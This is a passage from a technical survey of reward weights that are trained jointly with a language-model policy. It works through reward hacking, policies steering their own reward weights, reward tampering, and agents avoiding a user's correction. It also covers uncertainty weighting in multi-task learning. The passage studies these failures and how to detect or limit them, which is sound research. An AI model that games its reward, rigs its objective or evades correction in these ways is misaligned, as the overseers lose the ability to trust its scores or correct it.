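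A more recent candidate is *SuS*, in which Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026) train a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. They add two exploration bonuses to a correctness reward, one for "strategy stability" and one for "strategy surprise", and describe the bonuses' coefficients as meta-learned during training. They report that the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 12.1% to 14.2% on 200 held-out problems.

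Kashirskiy and Makarov's settings table lists coefficients of 1.0 for stability and 0.0 for surprise, which is exactly a corner. The stability bonus also scored higher, averaging between 0.92 and 0.97 during training, while the surprise bonus stayed near 0.3. The derivation predicts this pattern, but someone may have set the coefficients by hand, since the paper presents them as settings and gives no update rule or record of how they changed. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. With a coefficient of zero on surprise, the full method should be the same as the stability-only variant, which scored 12.5%. A separate sensitivity analysis puts the best coefficients at about 1.0 and 0.5. The paper is weak evidence both for drift and for the claim that learned coefficients work well.

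The best controlled experiment on a trained mixture is the Alice and Bob study, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, although it mixes policies instead of rewards. Its theory holds the component policies fixed, but its language-model runs train them together with the mixture. Training on the A questions made the model switch to Alice rather than teaching Bob to answer them. Training on the B questions selected Bob, and Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way. Final accuracy on the trained questions was close to the original model's 0.65, so training had mostly changed which policy the model expressed. A mixing share can therefore plausibly change faster than the abilities of the policies it mixes, which is the dangerous order in the worked example.

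### Near misses

Several other methods change the reward weights while the policy learns, but they judge the weights by something other than the current combined reward. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write counsellors' replies using rewards for reflection quality, fluency and coherence. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error what works best, chose which reward's weight to increase. It received credit for the total improvement in the three rewards, weighted equally, on separate development data, so changing the weights alone gained it no credit.

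*DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020), an earlier method, uses a bandit to choose one reward to train on at a time. In the simpler of its two versions, the bandit's feedback is the average of all the validation scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 based on its recent history, so a reward can't get more training merely because its scores are high. *Automatic Reward Shaping* (2025) also uses separate objectives for the policy and the weights. It trains a robot's policy on the weighted reward and adjusts the weights to meet the task criteria.

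Some recent methods push the weights in the opposite direction. *MetaRubric* (2026) grades a language model's responses against groups of criteria and gives more weight to the groups that the model fails more often than average. *JudgePanel* and Ramesh and colleagues likewise increase the weight on signals or tasks where performance is poor. Their success suggests that moving weights can be useful, but it doesn't test weights that follow the highest score.

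*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers a related case, in which designers refit a reward model as the policy's responses shift. It concludes that the joint process either keeps moving or settles only at a degenerate point where the reward no longer ranks responses. The worked example instead settles at either of two ends, and at both the reward still ranks one response above the other. A check for a reward that has stopped ranking responses would therefore not detect a problem at the template end. Lu and colleagues raise the possibility of weights collapsing to zero or reaching one, and prove that their gradient-based rule keeps the ratio between any two weights bounded. That proof doesn't cover weights trained on the combined reward.

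The two stable ends, the learning-rate threshold and the case in which a moving weight corrects a bad starting choice are therefore supported only by derivation. So is the claim that an offset can change which end training reaches, though that would be easy to test. A researcher could repeat a run in which a trained weight drifted to brevity, this time adding a constant to every correctness score. The constant should make no difference to what the policy learns if the weights are fixed, but a large enough constant should make a trained weight drift to correctness instead.

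## When the drift counts as gaming

In the fast-weight run, the combined reward rose from 0.36 to 0.98 while the policy almost stopped solving the problem. Many people would call that gaming, but the word can refer to three different events, which are conveniently called reweighting, reward hacking and steering. In reweighting, the weight moves while the policy stays the same, so the score rises without any change in the responses. In reward hacking, the policy adapts to the new weight and gets worse at what the designer wanted. In steering, the policy learns a behaviour because it moves the weight.

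### How much of a gain comes from reweighting

With the policy frozen at p = 0.5, any rise in J comes from reweighting. For example, moving a from 0.8 to 0.2 raises J from 0.36 to 0.54.

In joint training the scores and the weights change together, and the product rule separates their effects:

dJ = (w₁dJ₁ + … + w_K dJ_K) + (J₁dw₁ + … + J_K dw_K).

The first bracket is the policy part, the gain from changes in the signals' scores at the current weights. The second is the reweighting part, the gain from changes in the weights at the current scores. Between two checkpoints, the split is exact if each change in J_i is multiplied by the average of w_i at the two checkpoints, and each change in w_i by the average of J_i. The calculation needs only the weights and each signal's average score, so logging it adds almost no overhead.

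A designer can also log a reference score, the combined reward computed with frozen weights so that reweighting can't raise it. In the worked example, with the weight a frozen at the designer's 0.8, the reference score is 0.52 − 0.32p.

The table applies both measures to the slow-weight and fast-weight runs, adding up the split along each run.

| Run | Steps | Rise in J | Share from reweighting | Change in reference score |
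|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weight | 0 to 100 | 0.06 | about 20% | +0.05 |
| Slow weight | 0 to 1,000 | 0.21 | about 30% | +0.15 |
| Fast weight | 0 to 100 | 0.08 | about 80% | +0.02 |
| Fast weight | 0 to 1,000 | 0.62 | about 45% | −0.15 |

After 100 steps the reference score is up in both runs, so it gives no warning yet. The split already differs between them, with reweighting supplying most of the gain in the fast run and little in the other. Later the fast run's reweighting share drops below half because the policy is now learning the template, and every extra template counts as a policy gain because *a* is near zero. A large policy part therefore doesn't show that the policy is getting better by the designer's standard. The reference score measures that, so it works best to use both.

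Both have weaknesses. The reweighting part depends on scoring conventions. If the designer adds 0.5 to every correctness score, the same move from a = 0.8 to 0.2 changes J by −0.12 instead of +0.18. The reference score is only as good as the reference weights. In the earlier case where the rewards started with equal weights and the learned weight moved toward correctness, the score at a reference of a = 0.5 would fall from 0.42 to 0.40 as the policy gave up the template, even though most designers would welcome that change. Logging each signal's average score as well is safer, since those averages don't depend on any choice of weights.

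### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Training optimises a proxy for the true reward. The two reward functions are unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can never lower the true reward.

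Suppose the true reward is J at a = 0.8. Reweighting with a frozen policy doesn't meet the definition, because it involves only one policy. When the policy can choose only between solve and template, the combined reward at any weight above 4/7 ranks all policies as the true reward does. The weight can therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.58 without making the reward hackable. Below 4/7, the combined reward reverses the ranking of every pair of policies.

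This tolerance disappears once the policy can also write the concise solution, which is correct with probability 0.55 and brief with probability 0.9. At a = 0.8, a policy that writes the concise solution 80% of the time and the template 20% of the time scores 0.54, while one that always solves the long way scores 0.52. At a = 0.85 their order reverses, with 0.51 for the mixed policy and 0.54 for the long one. Any change in a, however small, reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. This agrees with the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues: if a policy can vary its probabilities freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

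The theorem sets a very strict standard, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. At a = 0.85, the concise solution earns the most of the three responses, so training still ends at the response the designer prefers.

Weights can drift further without becoming hackable when the policy has only a finite set of options. In one published example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 on the attic, bedroom and kitchen are unhackable. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 are hackable, because they favour cleaning the attic alone over cleaning both other rooms. Joint training tends to push the weights towards a corner like this second set, where one term has all the weight.

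Reward hacking is judged run by run. It happened in the fast-weight run, where the reference score climbed to about 0.39, then fell to 0.21 while J kept rising. The slow-weight run doesn't count as hacking, because J and the reference score both rose.

Making the weight trainable also allows hacking that a fixed weight of 0.8 would prevent. Joint training searches over pairs of p and a, and J is higher at p = 0.5 with a = 0.2 (0.54) than at p = 0.4 with a = 0.8 (0.39). Under the designer's weights, the policy with p = 0.4 is better, scoring 0.39 against 0.36 for the policy with p = 0.5.

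### When an agent can rig what it learns to want

Steering requires a reward function that depends on what the agent does. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their reward function while they are already maximising it. They describe the learning process as a rule that looks at the agent's complete history h of actions and observations and gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The agent then maximises the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities:

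e(h) = sum over R of P(R | h) × R.

They distinguish processes by how far the agent can affect this average:

- Uninfluenceable: facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts.
- Unriggable: the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows.
- Riggable: the agent can change the expected value of e(h) through its choice of policy.

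Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a weaker form of the converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour.

The average e(h) has the same form as a combined reward, with probabilities in place of reward weights. If we read the weights as probabilities, joint training is riggable, because the final weights depend on how often the policy writes templates.

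In their running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Becoming a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and gives a reward of 1. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can pick the career by picking the parent. If each parent is independently equally likely to say either career, both choices give a 50% chance of banker. The process is then unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent changes the answer whenever the parents disagree.

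Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose.

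A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss on every candidate reward. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her instead of the father then reduces the banker reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor reward from 1 to 0. The agent asks her anyway, because it scores asking her by the banker reward (9) and asking the father by the doctor reward (1). Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can never happen with an unriggable process. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate reward functions produces it.

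In their counterfactual remedy, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing the message.

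They tested this in a small grid where an agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood next to the starting square and the mother stood further away. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward. A standard agent and a counterfactual agent both used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience.

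| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

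When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent scored 4.9 on its own objective. As long as it asked nobody, the learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so the money was worth half of 10. As with J in the fast-weight run, the score looked good because the measure had moved in the agent's favour.

The counterfactual remedy would stop a policy from steering its reward weights, but it wouldn't stop the drift. If a designer trained the weight a only on responses from a frozen copy of the starting policy, with p = 0.5, the trained policy couldn't affect it. But brevity outscores correctness in those responses, so a would still fall toward 0, and the policy would eventually learn the template.

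### When training rewards steering

A riggable process makes steering possible, but the policy learns to steer only if training gives it credit for moving the weight. Ordinary policy-gradient training gives no such credit because it treats a as a constant. At a = 0.8, the slope for p is 0.8 − 1.4a = −0.32, and no term accounts for how more templates now will lower a later. The feedback loop between the policy and the weight can still end at the template, but each policy update responds only to the current weight.

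In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if it does. In ordinary joint training, an incentive to steer may be present, but the policy gradient keeps it from being revealed.

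One way to reveal it is to let the policy output the weight. Choosing the weight is then an action, and training reinforces whichever choice is followed by a high combined reward. In the worked example, the policy maximizes its reward by setting a = 0 and writing the template, which earns 1 every time. A language model would be in a similar position if it wrote its own grading criteria, set the points for each, and received the resulting grade as its reward.

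The incentive also appears if the policy's return covers several weight updates. At a = 0.8 a template earns less than a solution, so steering lowers reward at first. But if enough templates push a toward 0, later templates earn more than solving ever can, and over a long enough period these gains exceed the early loss.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a result of this kind for agents that can change a person's preferences. It covers cases with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. An agent with a long enough planning horizon has an incentive to trigger the switch if the long-run average reward afterwards is higher than any it could get without switching. In one of their examples, a user gives −100 to the first conspiracy video, becomes a conspiracy theorist, and gives 100 to each later one,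 so showing the videos yields a net gain over any horizon longer than two steps. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a reward weight, which moves gradually and can move back, but there is the same trade-off between losing reward now and gaining more later.

Short horizons offer only partial protection. Krueger and colleagues tested agents in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. The agents trained only on immediate reward, so they should have learned to defect, and with a basic policy-gradient method they did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the weakest agents in a group with copies of the strongest. With large groups, many agents learned to cooperate. A different outer loop, which maximised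 total reward over T steps, had the same effect only when T was greater than 1.

Teams that tune joint training could easily create an outer loop like this by accident. If they start several runs with different learning rates and keep the ones with the highest combined reward, they select for mixing weights that change quickly and policies that write templates, even though no single policy update rewards steering. Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in the prisoner's dilemma by rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of an agent's earlier moves went to a different agent. The same method did not work in their simulated news recommender.

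Finally, the code itself can create the incentive if gradients pass through the weight update. Suppose the program updates a first, with a step size of 0.5 applied directly to a, then calculates how p affects J after that update. At p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the update moves a to 0.65. If the program treated this new a as a constant, the slope for p would be 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.65 = −0.11, which favours solving. But the program also counts the effect of p on the weight. Raising p lowers the updated a at a rate of 0.7, and lowering a raises J at a rate of 0.3, which adds 0.21 to the slope. The total is +0.10, so training now favours the template, although a is still above 4/7. A step of 0.5 is unrealistically large, but the effects of many small updates can add up if the program differentiates through all of them. The programmer can prevent this by having the software treat the updated weight as a constant.

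### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. They define an agent as tampering with its reward function if it changes the function by breaking a condition the designer relies on, such as the agent leaving the reward program's code alone. Exploiting a flawed reward function without changing it doesn't count.

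Their main example has reward weights that the agent can physically reach. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and earns

(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal).

The user wants diamonds, but the weights start out wrong and reward rocks. Stepping on a weight's tile switches that weight between −1 and +1, and visiting the user sets both weights correctly. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

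One solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a future change to the weights can't make a plan look better. The result depends on whether the agent, when planning, takes into account that changed weights would change its later actions. In the example, an agent that does this avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would make it stop. An agent that plans as though its current weights will govern all its future actions has no reason to avoid or cause a correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

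An ordinary policy gradient with a constant weight is closer to the agent that ignores future changes. The choice of algorithm matters, as *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows for a related problem in which something outside the agent overrides its actions. Q-learning ignores the overrides, while Sarsa, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, adapts to them. Whether a method is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is running, or off-policy doesn't reliably predict how it will behave.

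Judging plans by the current weights removes the incentive to steer those weights, but a separate update can still make them drift. Freezing the initial weights would stop the drift, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If the user is already a conspiracy theorist when their system starts, and the system judges everything by his initial preferences, its best policy is to keep him that way.

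### The case for and against the word

Gaming usually means raising a score by a route that its designer didn't intend, and drift fits that description. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender that becomes more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call this a form of cheating because the algorithm "changed the task rather than solving it as intended". Moving the weight from correctness to brevity also changes the task. Gaming doesn't require intent. The definition of hackable rewards compares only scores, and a standard example of reward hacking is a game-playing agent whose boat circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race.

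One argument against calling the drift gaming is that a designer who trains the weights to maximise J has set a problem whose solution is a corner, so the optimiser is solving it correctly. Because the designer also wrote the rule that moves the weights, drift isn't tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition either, unless the designer was relying on the weights to stay fixed. (Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle penalise tampering, which would make tampering another case of exploiting a flawed reward, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.) Calling the drift gaming can also lead a team to search the model's responses for tricks, when the weight would have drifted just as readily with a frozen policy. And drift sometimes corrects a bad starting weight.

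The case against calling the drift gaming seems stronger when only the weights change, because the responses are the same and the fault lies in the objective used to train the weights. But "reward hacking" is accurate once the reference score falls while the combined reward J rises, whether or not anything steered the weight.

Showing that the policy steers the weight takes more evidence, and a replay could supply some. The designer records the path of the weight during a joint run, then trains a fresh copy of the starting policy while the weight follows that path regardless of what the policy does. Under an ordinary policy gradient, each update uses only the current value of the weight, so the two policies should turn out alike apart from random variation. If the first policy consistently writes more templates than the second, its training probably gave it credit for moving the weight.

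## Penalties and limits on the weight

A designer can keep training the weight on the combined reward J but limit its movement. A penalty discourages large moves, a floor or cap prevents them, and a low learning rate slows them. The weight still moves toward the signal with the higher score, but it may stop at a safer value.

### Entropy and divergence penalties

The entropy of the weights, H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + w_K ln w_K), is zero at a corner and largest when all the weights are equal. Adding t × H to J, where t is a positive number that sets the strength, therefore rewards spreading the weight out. With the policy frozen, the best weights make J_i − t(ln w_i + 1) the same for every signal, which gives

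w_i ∝ exp(J_i/t),

scaled so that the weights sum to one. Putting these weights back into the objective gives

t × ln(exp(J₁/t) + … + exp(J_K/t)).

This is a softened maximum. For small t it is close to the largest J_i, and for large t it ranks policies by the plain average of their scores. If the weights keep pace with the policy, the policy learns to maximise this quantity.

The designer can instead penalise distance from chosen weights w⁰. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of w_i ln(w_i/w⁰_i), which is zero only when the two sets of weights agree. The best weights become

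w_i ∝ w⁰_i exp(J_i/t),

and the policy's objective becomes t × ln(w⁰₁ exp(J₁/t) + … + w⁰_K exp(J_K/t)). An entropy bonus is the special case in which w⁰ is uniform, apart from a constant. Language-model training often uses the same penalty on the policy itself. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* sets out, the best policy then has probabilities proportional to the reference policy's, multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

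At p = 0.5 in the worked example, correctness averages 0.3 and brevity 0.6, and the best weights on correctness are as follows.

| Strength | Entropy bonus | Penalty toward 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| t = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Only the 0.75 is above the 4/7 needed to favour solve.

### The effect on the policy

Both expected scores are linear in p. A softened maximum of linear functions is convex, so it is highest at p = 0 (always solve) or p = 1 (always template), and we only need to compare those two values.

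The entropy bonus never makes solve the better outcome. With x = exp(0.2/t), which is always above 1, the sum inside the logarithm is x³ + x for solve (scores 0.6 and 0.2) and 1 + x⁵ for template (scores 0 and 1). Template's sum is larger by (x − 1)(x⁴ + x³ − 1), which is positive at every t. This is because the bonus pulls toward equal weights, which already favour template.

A strong bonus is worse than a weak one here. Once t exceeds about 1.39, the weight on correctness stays below 4/7 even when the policy always solves the problem. Always solving is then no longer stable, and even the slow-weight run described earlier would end with the policy using the template.

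Still, an entropy term does help with the problem people usually notice, which is that training collapses to a single task. *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) trained task weights on the same training set as the network and found that this reduced to learning one task, which badly hurt performance. It cites earlier work that added an entropy term to keep an auxiliary task from vanishing. Keeping every task in use may be enough if equal weights are roughly right.

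The penalty that pulls the weights toward 0.8 and 0.2 does better. Solve becomes the joint optimum when 0.8x³ + 0.2x exceeds 0.8 + 0.2x⁵, which happens only if t is above about 0.305.

| Strength t | Objective at solve | Weight on correctness at solve | Objective at template | Weight on correctness at template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.995 | 0.84 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
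| 1 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At t = 0.5, solve is the better endpoint, but a run that gets near the template can still get stuck there because the weight on correctness there is only 0.35. The template endpoint disappears when t exceeds 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. A smaller t is enough for a run that starts at p = 0.5 and a = 0.8. If t is above about 0.27, the weight can't fall below 4/7 before the policy improves, so the run ends at solve however fast the weight learns.

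The penalty also protects concise solutions. In the earlier case with a concise solution, training moves the policy to the long one once a passes about 0.93. With t above about 0.32, a stays below that level even when the policy always uses the long solution, so training can still move the policy to the concise one, which is better.

Under either penalty, the weight still depends on scoring conventions. At t = 1, adding 0.5 to every correctness score moves the weight from 0.75 to 0.83 under the penalty that pulls the weights toward 0.8 and 0.2. Because t is in the same units as the rewards, a value that strongly limits the weight's movement when scores run from 0 to 1 may barely limit it when they run from 0 to 10.

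Weight decay, another common choice, penalises the squared size of trained numbers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* offers it as an option to stop its expert weights from growing without limit. If a designer applied it with strength λ to reward weights that need not sum to one, the best weights would be w_i = J_i/(2λ). This would stop the growth, but λ would not change each reward's share of the total, and only the shares matter under GRPO. At p = 0.5, for example, correctness would get a third of the total at every λ. On softmax logits, weight decay pulls toward equal weights, as the entropy bonus does. Some optimisers apply weight decay by default, so a programmer may add this pull unintentionally.

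### Floors and caps

If the correctness weight has a floor f, the maximum of J at the template end is 1 − f, reached when the weight equals f. J is still 0.6 at the solve end, so solve is the global optimum for any floor above 0.4.

A floor of 0.5 isn't enough to make training safe. In the fast-weight run, the weight still drops to the floor, and at equal weights the policy still learns the template. Only a floor above 4/7 prevents the policy from ending at the template, because the policy then moves toward solve at every weight the floor allows.

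Floors in practice are often much lower and the same for every term. *RAPID* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) trains a small language model to imitate a larger one using three losses (measures of error), and clips each loss's share of the weight to between 0.05 and 0.80 so that no loss dominates or disappears. With two reward signals, those limits would keep a between 0.2 and 0.8, so the template end would score 0.8 and the solve end 0.52. No floor that applies equally to both signals can make solve the global optimum in the worked example, because the highest such floor is one half.

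A range set around the designer's own value works better. Between a = 0.6 and a = 0.9, the concise solution always earns the most, followed by the long solution and then the template, which is how the designer would rank them. But J is linear in a, so training will only move the weight to one of the two limits the designer chose, 0.6 or 0.9.

### Slow and frozen weights

Keeping the weight's learning rate below the earlier threshold (about 1.8 times the policy's learning rate for the start at p = 0.5 and a = 0.8) helps restrain the weight and is easy to try, but it doesn't remove the template end.

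Freezing the weight partway through a run can help or do lasting harm, depending on when it is done. In the fast-weight run, a is 0.67 after 50 steps, and freezing it at that point leads the policy to solve the problem. After 100 steps a is 0.50, and freezing it then guarantees that the policy ends up using the template.

Freezing the weight at the start is safer. With the weight fixed at a = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, the policy takes a little over 120 steps to bring its template share below 2/7. Correctness then has the higher average, and a weight released at that point rises, whatever its learning rate. A designer could wait until the main reward's average overtakes the auxiliary reward's before releasing the weight, although adding a constant to either reward would shift that point.

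### What learning still adds

The penalty toward w⁰ and the range around 0.8 succeed because they reintroduce the designer's judgement about the weights. A designer who knows w⁰ well enough to penalise departures from it could instead fix the weights there.

Designers often know the right weights only roughly. In the earlier example, where the policy used the template 20% of the time and the weights started equal, a moving weight rescued the run. A penalty toward equal weights would have allowed that rescue only if t were below about 0.42, even if the weight adjusted instantly. A penalty strong enough to prevent harmful drift therefore also blocks useful corrections. Choosing t well requires knowing how wrong w⁰ is, which can't be determined from J.

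For large t, the policy's objective under the penalty is approximately

w⁰₁J₁ + w⁰₂J₂ + w⁰₁w⁰₂(J₁ − J₂)²/(2t).

Fixed weights would give only the first two terms. Learning the weights adds the third, a bonus for policies whose scores are far apart. This bonus could be useful if the signals were alternatives, such as two routes to the same goal, and the policy needed only one. It is the wrong incentive for correctness and brevity, because the designer wants both.

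With t just above 0.91, which is strong enough to be safe from any mixed start, the weight settles between 0.57 and 0.86. Every weight in that range ranks solve above template, just as 0.8 does. A fixed weight would have produced the same policy more simply, so a penalised weight seems hard to justify unless the designer has a separate reason to think higher-scoring signals deserve more weight.

### Uncertainty weighting

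A popular method in supervised learning trains weights on the same sum they combine, with no weights set by a designer. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one network to label the pixels of a street image, separate individual objects and estimate depth. Each task has its own loss, in its own units. They warn that weights trained directly on a weighted sum of losses would "quickly converge to zero", and they derive an extra term that prevents this.

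The derivation treats each task's errors as Gaussian noise with variance σ². The negative log-probability of the data is then, up to a constant,

L/(2σ²) + ln σ,

where L is the squared error. Training adjusts one σ per task along with the network. Raising σ reduces the weight 1/(2σ²) on the loss, but it also raises ln σ. The derivative with respect to σ is −L/σ³ + 1/σ, which is zero when

σ² = L.

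At that point the effective weight is 1/(2L), so a task with a loss of 0.1 gets ten times the weight of a task with a loss of 1.

Substituting σ² = L into the objective gives ½ + ½ ln L, so the network in effect minimises the sum of the logarithms of its losses. Halving any loss lowers the objective by the same amount, whether the loss was large or small. The units of a loss don't matter either, because multiplying a loss by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. This insensitivity to scale is the method's main attraction. But ln L has no lower limit, so a task whose loss is close to zero keeps gaining weight, which drives its loss lower still. This feedback loop resembles the one between reward weights and policy.

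Kendall and colleagues compared the method with a grid of fixed weights on small street images. When models were trained on pixel labelling and depth together, learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533, against 0.573 for the best fixed pair. But all the models used the same learning rate, and only the fixed weights had to sum to one, so some of the gain may have come from a different effective step size.

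### Failures and repairs

*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) later found that the learned weights can be slow to adapt and can concentrate on a few tasks. In one experiment, the same network was trained from two sets of starting weights on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. The starting values affected the weights for about 100 of the 400 training epochs (passes through the data). On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 attributes of a face, most of the relative weight went to a few tasks. Training losses for most tasks fell nearly to zero, while performance on new images suffered. For the attribute "bald", the test loss was lowest at epoch 5. The average error was 9.26%, slightly worse than with equal weights (9.00%) or separate networks (9.24%).

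Their correction computes 1/L directly from each batch and passes it through a softmax with temperature T, so a task's weight is proportional to exp(1/(L × T)). This has the same form as the entropy-bonus weights, with 1/L in place of the expected score. The correction cut the CelebA error to 8.95%. The designer must tune T, whose best value ranged from 2 to 100 across datasets and networks.

Other fixes change the penalty. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (Liebel and Körner, 2018) replaces the logarithmic term with ln(1 + σ²) because the original can make the total loss negative. The change also weakens the preference for easy tasks. At a loss of 0.01, the weight settles at 50 with the original term and at about 7 with the new one. *Semi-MoE* (2025), which segments images of tissue, weights each loss by e^(−σ) and adds γe^σ, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. Setting the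 derivative to zero gives a weight of √(γ/L), so a tenfold difference in loss produces only about a threefold difference in weight.

Bounds are also common. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (2026) clamps each log-variance, ln σ², to a fixed range for numerical stability. Subedi (2026), in *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, keeps each log-variance within an interval that shifts with the current batch's losses, and trains the network and the weights on separate objectives. In a synthetic test that multiplied losses by up to 1,000, the score under ordinary uncertainty weighting fell from 0.780 to 0.637, while the score under Subedi's method stayed near 0.78.

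That result looks odd because weights of exactly 1/L would cancel any such rescaling. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) prove this invariance in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, but they assume that σ is already at its best value. Gradient descent has to move σ to that value, and a thousandfold change in a loss shifts the best value of ln σ² by about 6.9. The slow adaptation that Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw would probably explain much of the drop. Ordinary uncertainty weighting scored higher than Subedi's method when the tasks conflicted or the data were noisy.

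Separating the updates can prevent the weights from learning to balance the losses. Swift and Psounis learn a log-variance s_i for each loss and add the sum of the s_i to the objective, but they block gradients through the weights. They note that the gradient on every s_i is then 1. Each s_i therefore falls at the same rate regardless of its loss, and this common change cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The balance between losses changes only through a preset rule that compares each loss with its recent average.

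### Comparison with fixed weights

Kirchdorfer and colleagues ran the most useful comparison against fixed weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives the average percentage by which the shared network did worse than separate networks, so lower is better, and a negative number means the shared network did better. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes, and the three networks are listed from weakest to strongest.

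| Dataset and network | Equal weights | Tuned fixed weights | Uncertainty weighting | Softmax version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, SegNet | 59.9 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| NYUv2, SegNet | 4.6 | −5.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-50 | −7.1 | −9.7 | −7.2 | −9.8 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-101 | −10.1 | −12.5 | −10.4 | −12.3 |

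Tuned fixed weights beat the original method in four of the six settings, including all three on NYUv2. Finding those weights requires a search. Three tasks with a step of 0.1 give 36 combinations to try, and a grid search over CelebA's 40 tasks is infeasible. The choice of method also mattered less on the stronger networks. On NYUv2, the gap between the best and worst methods was 13.0 points for SegNet and about 3 for the other networks.

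Equal weights can also do better than they do in this table. In three of four setups, Elich and colleagues found that equal weights with the Adam optimiser gave a result that no other run beat on every measure. Adam by itself partly cancels the scale of the losses, which is much of what uncertainty weighting is for.

More recent results are mixed. In Subedi's NYUv2 runs, static weights gave the best pixel labelling, with a score of 0.341 against 0.281 for ordinary uncertainty weighting and 0.312 for the bounded version. Both learned methods did better than static weights on depth and surface orientation. Uncertainty weighting is a reasonable way to avoid searching for weights when losses have different units, but it doesn't reliably beat tuned weights.

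### Why it does not transfer to rewards

The solution σ² = L needs a positive loss. *REFINE* (2026), which applies uncertainty weighting to models of movement paths, states this condition explicitly when it derives the 1/L weight. A reward becomes a loss when its sign is reversed, so a signal with a positive average J_i has the objective

−J_i/(2σ²) + ln σ.

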